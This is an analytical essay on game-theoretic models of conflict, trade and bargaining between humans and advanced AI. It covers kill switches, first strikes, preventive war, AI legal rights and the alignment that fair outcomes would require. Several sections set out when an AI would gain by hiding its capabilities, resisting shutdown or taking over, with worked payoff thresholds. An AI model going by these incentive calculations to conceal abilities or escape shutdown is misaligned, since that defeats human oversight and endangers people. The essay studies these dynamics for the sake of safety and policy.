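- Highly capable AIs are not too common. In the example they can make up at most 40% of all AIs, because otherwise humans would no longer trust a low score.

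If aligned AIs hid their capabilities less often than misaligned ones, hiding would again be evidence of misalignment. In the example, if every misaligned AI hid its capabilities but only half of the aligned ones did, the chance that an AI caught hiding was misaligned would rise from 40% to 57%.

An aligned AI might also hide for the sake of humans. If it knows that it is aligned, it knows that humans would lose 100 points by halting it rather than letting it continue. An AI that is unsure of its own alignment has no such reason to hide. Like the humans, it knows only that such an AI is worth −60 to them on average. As in the Off-Switch Game, this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to leave the decision to humans, but that reason would be enough only if the AI did not also value continuing for its own sake.

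Mohseni cites evidence from 2025 that language models can deliberately underperform on capability tests when someone makes them. This shows that they can hide their abilities, but not that they would choose to. He advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, since such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its abilities. Humans would also need some evidence of alignment, so that an aligned system could gain by being open about what it can do.

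Concealment can also make a human first strike more likely, because an AI that hides its capability may also be hiding its power to retaliate. If *s* is really 0.5 but humans believe it is 0.9, they will expect 108 from a strike that is worth 60, and they may attack a system that has an even chance of disabling them in return.

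## Does expecting a long future together keep the peace?

In most of the examples so far, each side chooses between peace and attack only once. Humans and AI systems would face that choice again every day, and a side that expects many more days of peace has more to lose by breaking it. Telser's self-enforcing agreements work this way, but they need a victim who is still there to end the agreement, and the victim of a kill switch may not be.

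### When the victim comes back

Suppose first that a strike does only temporary damage, so both sides return for another round. If we divide the small model's illustrative payoffs at *s* = 0.9 by 100, each side gets 1 per round when both keep the peace and 0.54 when both strike. A side that strikes a peaceful opponent gets 1.08.

In a single round, striking is always better. But suppose that a strike leads both sides to attack from then on, as in the yearly prisoner's dilemma that illustrated Telser's rule. The attacker gains 0.08 now and loses 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 in each later round, so with a discount factor of δ, peace holds if

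0.08 ≤ 0.46δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.08/0.54 ≈ 0.15.

Peace can therefore last even if each side values the next round only 15% as much as this one. The threat behind it is credible because striking is the best reply to an opponent that strikes every time. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. They show only that peace is possible, since two sides that expect each other to attack in every round are also in equilibrium.

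The result also holds only if there is no known last round. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by striking in it. Because both will strike in the last round, neither gains anything by keeping the peace in the round before it. Both therefore strike in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A company that told an AI system the exact date of its deletion would create a known last round.

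### When the victim does not come back

A disabled side cannot punish anybody in the next round. Let *b* be what a side gets in each round after a permanent victory. In the small model, *b* is 1.2, because victory is worth 120 and peace is worth 100. If a strike succeeds with probability *s* and brings nothing when it fails, the two choices are worth

- peace: 1/(1 − δ)
- strike: (*s* × *b*)/(1 − δ)

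The winner of a strike enjoys the long future too, so the discount factor appears in the same place in both lines and cancels out. Peace therefore requires *s* × *b* to be at most 1, however patient the two sides are. At *s* = 0.9 the product is 1.08, so expecting a long future does not prevent a strike.

Patience can even cause the strike. Suppose fighting costs the attacker 2, once, whether it wins or loses.

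| Discount factor | Peace is worth | A strike is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 106 |

The side with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the peace because the extra 0.08 a round never makes up for the losses from fighting, but the side with 0.99 strikes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) found a similar reversal in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. In their model, both sides would do better today by settling, but a war can give the winner an advantage that lasts and grows. War therefore becomes more likely the more the sides value the future, even though neither has misjudged the other.

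Patience can also favour peace, because it favours whichever arrangement yields more per round once the fighting is over. Suppose *s* × *b* is 0.95, and a strike brings immediate loot worth 2 without harming the attacker. A side with a discount factor of 0.9 expects 11.5 from a strike and 10 from peace, so it attacks. At 0.99 it expects 97 from a strike and 100 from peace, so it waits.

### An AI that could be shut down at any time

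An AI system may also doubt that it has a long future under human control. Saklakov includes this doubt in his calculation of when a takeover benefits the AI. His AI earns a reward of 1 at each step while it runs. At each step, there is a 1% chance that humans shut it down permanently, and its discount factor is 0.99. It can instead take over immediately, and in his model a takeover always succeeds. The takeover uses up the first step and carries a one-time penalty of *C*, but nobody can shut the AI down afterwards.

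The AI must survive every earlier step to be running at a later one, so the value of its rewards under human control shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 with each step. Staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.25. A takeover is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) − *C*, or 99 − *C*, where *C* is the AI's loss from carrying it out. The AI therefore does better by taking over whenever *C* is less than 48.75.

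This AI earns 1 per step both before and after a takeover, so it gains only by removing the risk of shutdown. Without that risk, continuing to cooperate would be worth 100, and even a takeover with no penalty would be worth only 99.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. If making the attempt doesn't itself reduce the AI's payoff, a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. If the attempt reduces the payoff by 20 whether or not it works, the chance has to be above about 71%. Imperfect human defences can therefore deter an AI that takes this risk into account.

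They have to be much better against a more patient AI. In the table below, the AI always faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step. Saklakov works out the two values in the middle row, and the other values extend his example.

| Discount factor | Staying is worth | A free, certain takeover is worth | A free takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | never pays |
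| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 9% |

An AI with a discount factor of 0.999 would accept a 90% chance of losing everything to escape a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, because that risk makes it very unlikely to see most of the future it cares about. Designers might respond by building AI systems that care little about distant rewards. At a discount factor of 0.5, an AI would not attempt even a risk-free takeover if it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. Saklakov accepts that such a system would be less worrying, but it might also be bad at the long tasks that make up much of what people want from advanced AI.

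Humans could instead make shutdown rarer. If a takeover was certain to succeed but reduced the AI's payoff by 10, the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would stay under human control as long as the risk of shutdown per step was below about 0.125%, or one in 800. But the switch is a much weaker safeguard if humans almost never use it.

### Penalties that can be undone

Making shutdown temporary works better in this example. If humans still act with a probability of 1% per step, but only pause the AI for one step and then restart it, staying is worth 99.02. That is slightly more than a takeover that is certain to succeed and loses the AI nothing. The AI no longer has a reason to attack, even though humans intervene about as often as before.

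This depends on the AI trusting humans to restart it. If it thinks one pause in ten will be permanent, staying is worth only about 90, and the AI would do better by taking over if success were certain and it lost less than 9 in the process. That trust is hard to build because a pause and a deletion look the same to the AI at first.

Reversible penalties can also be graduated, with small penalties for small violations and larger ones for repeated or serious violations. Suppose peace is worth 1 a round to a side with a discount factor of 0.9, and that side can gain 0.05 by quietly taking more computing power than an agreement allows. Pausing it for the next round would take away 0.9, so the threat deters it if the chance of detection is above about 6%. Cutting its income by 10% for that round would take away only 0.09, so the chance of detection would have to be above about 56%. The other side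 can start with the mild penalty where violations are easy to detect and use heavier ones where they are harder to detect.

If humans broke a promise, an AI could penalise them in the same way, by working more slowly or withholding a service for a day. Both sides would survive these penalties, so both could use them again. If one side punished the other by mistake, it could stop the penalty and compensate the other side.

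A kill switch, by contrast, can punish only once, and it leaves nothing to deter the next offence. Salib and Goldstein's point that legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects deletion applies here too. If an AI had copied itself to an outside server and knew that humans would delete it for doing so, it would have no reason to avoid further offences. A smaller penalty for the escape would leave it with something to lose by offending again.

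Graduated penalties can stop a series of small violations from growing into a war, and they make peace more valuable by making mistakes less harmful. But somebody has to be left to impose them, so they cannot be used to punish a strike that permanently disables the victim.

### Would a right not to be deleted be enough?

The law could try to remove the fear of shutdown directly. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a social contract between humans and AI that would make deletion a crime and give AI systems ownership of their weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) and of the computers they need. Sekatskaya sees humans' power to turn a superintelligent AI off as the main reason it would have to take over. Saklakov's AI behaves the same way, and in his model a reliable right to continue running would end the conflict.

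Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right against shutdown would be reliable by itself, because it mostly moves value from humans to AI. The more it gives the AI, the more humans would gain by repealing it later. An AI that expects the repeal has a reason to attack before it comes, and humans who foresee this have a reason to attack first. Expecting the peace to end therefore gives both sides a reason to end it sooner, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

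Sekatskaya's contract includes more than the right to exist. Humans would extend rights gradually as each side proved trustworthy, and AI systems would pay taxes and be legally responsible for their actions. She expects them to keep to the contract because they would depend on human power grids and supply chains, and because several AI systems would join humans in stopping any that broke it. She grants that none of this guarantees peace. Her reasons also depend less on the right to exist than on what the two sides would keep doing for each other.

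### Replacing one large bargain with many small ones

Salib and Goldstein think the law can help here. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort, which means claiming compensation from someone who wrongfully harmed them. Companies aren't human either, and they already have these rights. Under current law, anyone who makes a deal with an AI can break it without penalty, and the AI's owner can forbid the deal or take the proceeds.

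The three rights depend on one another. An AI gains little from the right to make contracts if its owner can seize whatever it earns, so it also needs property rights. It needs protection from deliberate harm too, because people who could destroy it at will could force it to accept almost any terms.

Ordinary trade has the same problem as peace, on a smaller scale. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if one pays and the other delivers, and 1 each if neither does. A side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without enforcement they would not trade. If the victim can sue, the cheater has to hand over what it owes and both sides bear legal costs, which leaves them with 2 each, so honest trade is best for both.

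An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make a similar deal with another customer. Courts can enforce deals like this because the stakes are small and the victim survives to sue. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, but it doesn't have to if the two sides earn enough from small deals to make war unattractive.

The courts would be human, however, and an AI might not trust human judges to enforce the rules between humans and AIs. Repeated trade can help. If a cheated trader refused to trade again, the traders in the example would have no reason to cheat, even without a court, as long as the discount factor was at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The folk theorem works for small trades because a cheated trader can still respond, whereas the victim of a disabling strike cannot. Salib and Goldstein accept that neighbours who deal with each other often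 can manage without much law, but they expect an economy full of AI systems to be too large and impersonal for that.

### How much trade is enough?

Salib and Goldstein then add trade to their original game. In each round, a side can trade or attack. An attack ends the game and, as before, brings at most 5,000. A trade brings 3 to each side and lets the game continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from any attack, so the payoffs become:

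| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only for very patient traders. With a discount factor of 0.999 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3,000, so no number of them can reach 5,000. Reaching 5,000 requires a discount factor of at least 0.9994 per trade.

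That requirement is easier to meet if trades are frequent. A side with a discount factor of 0.9 per year would need about 176 evenly spaced trades a year to make peace worth 5,000. Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of contracts, which could easily meet this condition if each is worth an amount comparable to the 3 in their example.

A more serious problem is that they fix the value of victory at 5,000 while the value of trade keeps growing. A winner could use what it had captured year after year, so its gains would grow with time as well. The number of trades then no longer matters, and we only need to compare the value of each arrangement per round. In the small model at *s* = 0.9, a strike is worth 108, so trade would have to raise the value of peace from 100 to at least 108. If trade raised it above 120, peace would be worth more than even a strike that was certain to succeed.

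Trade can also increase what an attacker could seize, so it helps keep the peace only to the extent that its gains would disappear along with the trading partner. Suppose trade adds 20 points to the value of peace, but 15 of those come from machines and factories that an attacker could seize. Peace is then worth 120 and victory 135, and at *s* = 0.9 a strike is worth 121.5, so peace still fails. If an attacker could seize only 5 of the 20 points, victory would be worth 125 and a strike 112.5, and peace would hold.

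Even in the version with more than 5,000 for peaceful trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. They expect both sides to choose peace because it pays so much more, but it has to pay a good deal more to survive suspicion:

| Peaceful trade is worth | Trading is best while the believed chance of attack is below |
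|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 91% |

The 1,667 trades that make peace possible would therefore leave it extremely fragile. It would take 2,000 trades for each side to keep the peace despite a 50% chance that the other would attack, again ignoring discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that passing the law could reduce suspicion, because it would show that humans understood the gains from trade and intended to continue trading. Each completed trade would add a little more evidence of this.

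### What humans would have to sell

Trade needs two sides with something to offer. For now, people own nearly all the computers and are better than AI at many physical tasks. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even after AI systems become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A side has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than the other side by doing it.

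Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost work. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant despite being twice as fast.

An AI would probably be short of computing power rather than time, since it can copy itself but every copy needs chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could control robots to repair its own servers, but the chips doing that work could have been finding primes. It might do better to trade with people for the repairs, perhaps offering the formula for a new vaccine. The better it became at finding primes, the more it would lose by doing anything else, and the more it could offer people for the repairs and still benefit.

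The argument from comparative advantage works only while human workers use little of whatever the AI is short of, and it would fail once AI systems no longer needed anything from people. It also considers only two options, hiring people or leaving them out. An AI that could take control without killing its workers might force them to repair the servers without pay. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, but it has a reason to pay them only if they can refuse or resist.

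People who own AI systems have the same temptation. Salib and Goldstein say that contract rights for AIs would enrich both sides rather than take money from humans, which is true if the alternative is war. But a company that expects to keep control of its AI already receives everything the system earns, so it would see those rights as a loss. Owners would bear much of the cost of a peace that benefits everyone.

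Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human societies that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. The trial is the best evidence that trade was the cause, since peaceful cities may attract more traders. But it measured votes rather than violence, and none of these groups could permanently disable the other in a single strike.

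### Could trade arm the other side?

An AI that can earn and save money could buy more computers, weapons or political influence. The rights meant to keep the peace might then give it the means to win a war. Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously, but reply that peace depends on whether an AI would gain more from defeating humanity than from continuing to trade, not on whether it could win.

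They also argue that rights would make little difference to the weakest and the strongest systems. A weak system would remain harmless even if it had some money. If a little money were enough to make it dangerous, they say, it was never weak, since it could already have got the money by persuading people to help it or by copying itself elsewhere. A system strong enough to overpower humanity at no risk could do so with or without rights.

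That leaves systems of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein expect to attack as soon as they have a good opportunity if they have no rights. In their model, giving these systems rights can therefore only prevent a war or delay it. Rights would increase the danger only if the AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade. They accept that such a delay could be disastrous, because humans might have had some chance of winning the earlier war but would have none in the later one.

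To reduce this danger, they would make an AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They would also deny it some rights that people have. A right to improve itself could upset the balance of power very quickly, and a right to reproduce could let one system become millions. A general right to privacy would let it develop new abilities in secret.

The reply is convincing if war is otherwise almost certain, but that assumption depends on starting from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the small model starts at *s* = 0.5, where a strike is worth 60 and peace is already an equilibrium. Trade raises the value of peace from 100 to 105, but the AI spends its profits on security and weapons until its *s* reaches 0.9. A strike is now worth 108, more than peace, so trade has ended a peace that would have held without it. If trade had raised the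 value of peace to 110, the peace would have survived the same build-up.

The conditions that Salib and Goldstein attach to the rights may therefore matter as much as the rights. Humans would have to know what an AI was buying and be able to stop a dangerous purchase. A penalty would be most useful while the AI still had too much to lose by fighting over it. Freezing part of its account could work at that stage, but threatening to cancel all its rights would make it fear losing everything again, and trade was meant to remove that fear.

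## What happens as AI systems grow stronger and need humans less?

In most of the examples so far, the strength of the two sides stays the same. But AI systems are becoming more capable, and terms that suit both sides today may not suit the stronger one in a few years. Humans who expect to lose their advantage may use their kill switch while it still works.

### Why a declining side may strike

Suppose, again only for illustration, that humans and an AI divide a pot of 1 this year and another pot of 1 next year. A war this year would destroy 20% of each pot, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year, because the AI is growing stronger.

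| | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 | 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 |
| Peace, with all of this year's pot going to humans | 1 + 0.24 = 1.24 | 0 + 0.76 = 0.76 |
| The same peace, with a binding promise of 0.28 next year | 1 + 0.28 = 1.28 | 0 + 0.72 = 0.72 |

Next year, a war would be worth only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to humans, so the AI will have no reason to offer them more. The most it can offer this year to keep the peace is the whole first pot. Peace is then worth 1.24 to humans and war is worth 1.28, so they strike.

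Both sides could have done better without the war, which wastes 0.4. The AI would give humans 0.28 next year, or a little more, to avoid a war worth only 0.32 to it. But next year humans will accept 0.24 rather than fight, and the AI will know it. Unless something binds the AI to its promise of a larger share, humans have no reason to believe it.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) analyses this commitment problem between states. It stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. In this analysis, each side understands the other's strength and motives perfectly, so the war does not come from the kind of mistrust that prevents cooperation in a stag hunt. Better tests of AI capabilities would therefore not solve this problem, and could make it worse if they convinced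 humans that their advantage was about to disappear.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon concludes that this fear made them more willing to risk a war that other causes then helped bring about.

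The two-year example assumes that the AI, as the stronger side, makes the final offer next year. If humans made it, the AI would accept anything above the 0.56 it could expect from fighting, so humans could keep up to 0.44 and would have no reason to strike this year. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that war breaks out, whoever makes the offers, when the amount the growing side could get by fighting rises by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting now.

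In the example, the AI's value from fighting rises by 0.24, from 0.32 to 0.56, which is less than the surplus of 0.4. But if there is also a third year, in which humans again have a 30% chance of winning, striking immediately is worth 1.92 to humans, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.88 = 1.88. So they strike even if they will be making all the offers. A longer future makes this war more likely because humans have more to lose from their decline.

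If the future is endless and both sides are very patient, Powell's condition is that a single jump in the rising side's chance of winning leads to war if it is larger than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of everything there is to divide that war would destroy. With *d* = 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. With *d* = 0.5, it is 100 points, so no jump is large enough to cause war. A kill switch that would ruin both sides therefore protects peace against large changes in power. One that let humans delete an AI system with little damage to anything else would give them more reason to use it while they still could.

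The speed of the change also matters, because Powell's condition depends on how far power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next. A 50-point shift in one round exceeds the 25-point limit, but if it is spread evenly over ten rounds, each step is only 5 points and the two sides can keep adjusting their terms.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to shift the balance of power quickly. Developers keep adding data and computing power, which has improved AI systems fairly predictably. Some abilities appear suddenly after long periods in which a system lacked them. AI systems may also help build better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He recommends limiting how fast capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. Even if a fast-growing AI intended to keep the peace, it would have reason to fear a preventive strike by humans and might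 strike first.

### Bargaining over the switch itself

Goldstein points out that if humans and an AI tried to settle the matter by agreeing on an off switch, the agreement would itself shift power. Accepting the switch would weaken the AI, and humans could use their new strength to demand more. He sees the same difficulty in a right to self-improvement, since any compromise that allows some improvement also lets the AI become somewhat more powerful.

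States have faced this problem over territory. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

However, a concession that shifts power need not lead to war. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much it already holds. In his model, the states never fight as long as small concessions change the odds only slightly. The growing state demands only as much as the other will give up without fighting.

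This peace may still end badly for the weaker side. Suppose an AI makes all the demands, and its chance of winning a war always equals its share of the pot. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, and fighting would reduce humans' payoff by one round's pot. If humans begin with 80%, a war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to them. They get the same payoff by giving up one percentage point now and facing the same choice next round. They therefore give up one point every round and have nothing after 80 rounds. Fighting would never have been better for them, but with this discount factor they give almost no weight to the eightieth round when they make the first concession.

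Fearon found that the outcome depends on how much each concession adds to the stronger side's chance of winning. Suppose the AI starts with 20% of the pot and a 35% chance of winning, and each additional 10% of the pot raises that chance by only 5 percentage points. Each new demand is then smaller than the last, and humans permanently keep 30% of the pot. Offering an AI money or computing time for its own projects would therefore be safer than offering it control over networks, weapons or chip factories.

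Sudden jumps in power are harder to handle. In Fearon's model, any jump can lead to war if the two sides are patient enough, but Powell shows that this depends on how the model treats the damage from war. If war destroys 20% of everything, only a jump of about 25 percentage points or more is certain to prevent a deal. A switch that covered every copy of an AI system at once might raise humans' chance of winning from 40% to 80%, a jump large enough to prevent a deal. Installing it at one data centre at a time, in return for a concession each time, might not avoid this problem. If the AI could keep running from any data centre without a switch, the first nine of ten switches might change little, and nearly all the power would shift with the last one.

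In the two-period model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), war never occurs if the sides can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as over the pot, because the rising side can agree to grow less. In our example, the AI would only have to accept limits that left humans with a 35% chance of winning next year instead of 30%. A war next year would then be worth 0.28 to humans, so they could count on getting that much without trusting a promise.

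Chadefaux lists agreements of this kind, including arms treaties and demilitarised zones. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, but this did not prevent war a few days later. Chadefaux also notes that third parties and domestic politics can make such negotiations not worth pursuing, and that Fearon's peaceful result can fail if one side is more patient than the other. An AI developer that agreed to slow its systems down, for example, might fall behind its competitors. The chips that make a system dangerous may also make it useful. A system that can copy itself may value the future differently from a government that faces an election in two years.

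### How much can humans demand?

So far we have compared peace with war. Mohseni instead asks whether peace would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get a large enough share to sustain their work, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of what it could. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

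Let *c* be the loss that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human support. Suppose the AI has no concern for humans. If it reaches an agreement that leaves them a share *x*, it produces 1 − *x*. If it does not, it produces θ and loses *c*. It therefore prefers the agreement only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − *c*, which means that *x* has to be less than

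1 − θ + *c*.

Humans also need a minimum share to live as well as they did before AI. New technology lowers this share by letting them do more with less. Suppose they now need 10%.

| Independence (θ) | Conflict cost to the AI (*c*) | The AI would leave humans at most | Is 10% possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13% | Yes |

In the first row, humans are valuable enough to the AI that it gives them what they need. In the second, they add only 5% to its output, so an AI that doesn't care about them will not give them 10%. In the third, the threat of a fight gives the AI enough additional reason to provide what they need.

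The outcome also depends on the share that keeps human production going. If that share were 20%, the AI in the third row would not give it, because it would give at most 13%. It could still give less and do without human production, but then it would give up only about 8% to avoid a fight, less than the 10% humans need.

This shows what a human kill switch could do once human work is worth little, and why an AI would want to remove the switch. If the AI in the third row leaves humans 11%, it produces 0.89, compared with 0.87 after a conflict, so it accepts the agreement. But it would produce 0.95 if humans didn't exist or couldn't threaten it. Mohseni does not count such a relationship as mutually beneficial, since only the threat sustains it.

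Capability does not appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with humans and without them. Mohseni assumes that capability matters indirectly, because he expects more capable systems to be more independent and the damage humans can do to become smaller compared with what the systems can produce. If humans could destroy 80 units of output, *c* would be 0.08 for an AI able to produce 1,000 units, but only 0.008 for one able to produce 10,000.

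The second assumption is plausible for sabotage that does a fixed amount of damage, but less obvious for a kill switch. A switch with a 10% chance of disabling an AI completely would threaten about a tenth of its output, however large that output was. Then *c* would fall only if the switch became less likely to work or humans became less willing to use it. The same two factors determined whether a first strike would go unpunished in the small model.

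The first assumption is also uncertain. Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, so AI systems might always depend on people. He advises governments and developers to track how much AI still relies on humans for what it needs, such as labour, chips and electricity. Testing capability alone would not measure this dependence, because an AI could be brilliant at research and still need people to replace its failed hard drives.

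### A peaceful deal can be a bad one

If the condition holds, the AI would accept humans getting a large enough share, but humans might not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for humans that may be much worse than life before AI.

Suppose human well-being was 100 before AI and would fall to 50 if relations broke down. Humans need 10% of the resources to get back to 100, but 5% is enough to keep them working. An AI with all the bargaining power will then give them 5%, which leaves them at 62 under the function Mohseni uses for human well-being. They accept because 62 is better than 50. The agreement is peaceful and neither side would gain by breaking it off, but humans were better off before AI existed. This can happen even if the AI cannot produce anything without them.

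The result depends on how much the AI can hurt humans. Humans can refuse any offer that would leave them worse off than a breakdown would. The AI's half of a mutual kill switch makes a breakdown worse for them, so it can push them into accepting a poorer deal without ever being used. Many of the earlier models leave out this possibility because any peace counts as a success in them.

Mohseni illustrates the difference with a scenario in which an AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining, while humans need a third of the resources. A deal that would leave both sides better off than without each other remains possible until the AI's independence reaches about 0.67. But the deal they would actually reach leaves humans worse off than before AI once its independence reaches about 0.34.

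Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. When the AI had no concern for humans, a deal good for both sides was possible in 62% of the combinations, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they don't estimate how likely a good outcome is.

Competition between AI systems can ensure that humans receive the full value of what they supply, but it cannot increase that value. If several systems wanted to work with the same people, they would bid against each other until the winner gained nothing from the partnership. With θ = 0.95 and no conflict cost, that happens when humans get 5%.

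The same is true of comparative advantage, Salib and Goldstein's reason for thinking people could keep trading with much more capable AI. It ensures that human work still adds something to what an AI can produce, but humans can live as well as before only if their work adds more than the share of resources they need.

### How much would an AI have to care?

If an AI no longer needs humans and they cannot threaten it, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight α, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human well-being. The AI gives the remaining 1 − α to its own goal, so α = 1 means perfect alignment.

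Let κ be the AI's capability, measured as the output towards its own goal that it gets from each unit of resources, and let *h* be the share that humans need. Leaving them that share reduces the AI's own output by κ*h*. In return, human well-being reaches its level before AI, which is about 0.63 on Mohseni's scale. For this to be worthwhile to a fully independent AI, α has to be at least

κ*h* / (κ*h* + 0.63).

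With *h* = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.61 at a capability of 10, 0.94 at 100, and 0.99 at 1,000. The bound holds however the gains are divided, because it follows from the requirement that both sides be better off than they would be without each other.

The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal and human well-being. Mohseni mainly claims that, whatever the units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows. This depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, another unit of resources becomes ever more valuable for its goal relative to that unit's value to humans. This might be true of an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, but it might not be true of one whose goal is to run a single museum well, because extra resources would soon make little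 difference to the museum.

The alignment required depends heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. In the combinations where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do humans great harm, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value grew and 0.51 if it did not. Without that growth, no combination required close to perfect alignment.

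An AI may also care about the wrong thing. If developers train it on how satisfied people say they are, it may come to care more about their answers than about how well they live. In Mohseni's model, an AI with a nominal α of 0.9 bargains as if its α were about 0.82 when its target captures only half of human well-being.

Partial alignment can also make humans more willing to stop AI development, which brings back the problem of shifting power. Mohseni considers a case in which humans have a deal with a weak AI. They can halt its development and keep the deal, or let it grow much stronger and then bargain again. In his numerical example, capability rises from 2 to 100, across many combinations of how independent the AI later becomes and how well it can bargain. The table gives the share of these combinations in which humans would halt development even though both sides could gain by continuing.

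| Weight the AI gives to humans (α) | Humans halt at a loss to both sides in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% of cases |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

A partly aligned AI (α = 0.8) leaves humans all the resources while it is weak, so they have a lot to lose when it becomes more capable and its own goal starts to outweigh its concern for them. An AI with no concern for humans gives them less at the start, so they have less to protect. Improving alignment could therefore make a halt more likely, unless the improvement is very large. In practice, humans would also have to know when to halt, and an AI that expects to be stopped has a reason to hide how capable it is.

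### Which humans keep their leverage?

Humans would not all have the same power over an AI that still needed something from them. Suppose two groups can each supply electricity to an AI system. Each group's welfare was 100 before AI and would be 60 without a deal. If one group asks for enough to bring it back to 100, the other can win the contract by asking for slightly less. They keep undercutting each other until both ask for only enough to reach 60, even if the system cannot run without the electricity. Mohseni proves this for two or more identical suppliers.

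A supplier therefore needs a chokepoint, something that the AI cannot get from anyone else. A single company could be the only maker of an essential machine, or a coalition of suppliers could agree not to undercut one another. Proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres would preserve this leverage, but only for whoever controlled the chips and data centres.

Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. With no alignment, this small group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. To do the same, the rest of the population needs an alignment level (α) of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Humans could appear to be doing well on average while most were worse off than before AI.

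This gap comes from assuming that most people have less bargaining power than the small group and would suffer more in a conflict. If they matched the group in both respects, they would need no alignment when independence was 0.5. The assumption is reasonable for people who can easily replace one another, but it does not always have to hold. Strong unions or elected governments could give the wider population a say over the chokepoint. Otherwise, most people would depend on the goodwill of those who controlled it, much as they would depend on that of an independent AI.

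The chokepoint result is in tension with an earlier one. Humans are better able to survive a first strike if many separate groups can each cut off the AI. But to bargain well, those groups have to act together, or the AI can offer each of them a little to leave its switch alone. The groups could keep the switches in many places and still agree on common terms, but each would be tempted to make its own deal.

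### Would an independent AI leave humans alone?

One objection is that if AI makes the economy thousands of times larger, people could live well on a tiny part of it. Mohseni replies that an AI with no concern for humans still loses something with every unit it leaves them, however rich it is. He accepts that growth can reduce the care required. If capability rises from 10 to 1,000 while the share that humans need falls from 10% to 0.1%, the lower bound on α stays at 0.61 instead of rising to 0.99. He doubts that this share can keep falling so fast, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

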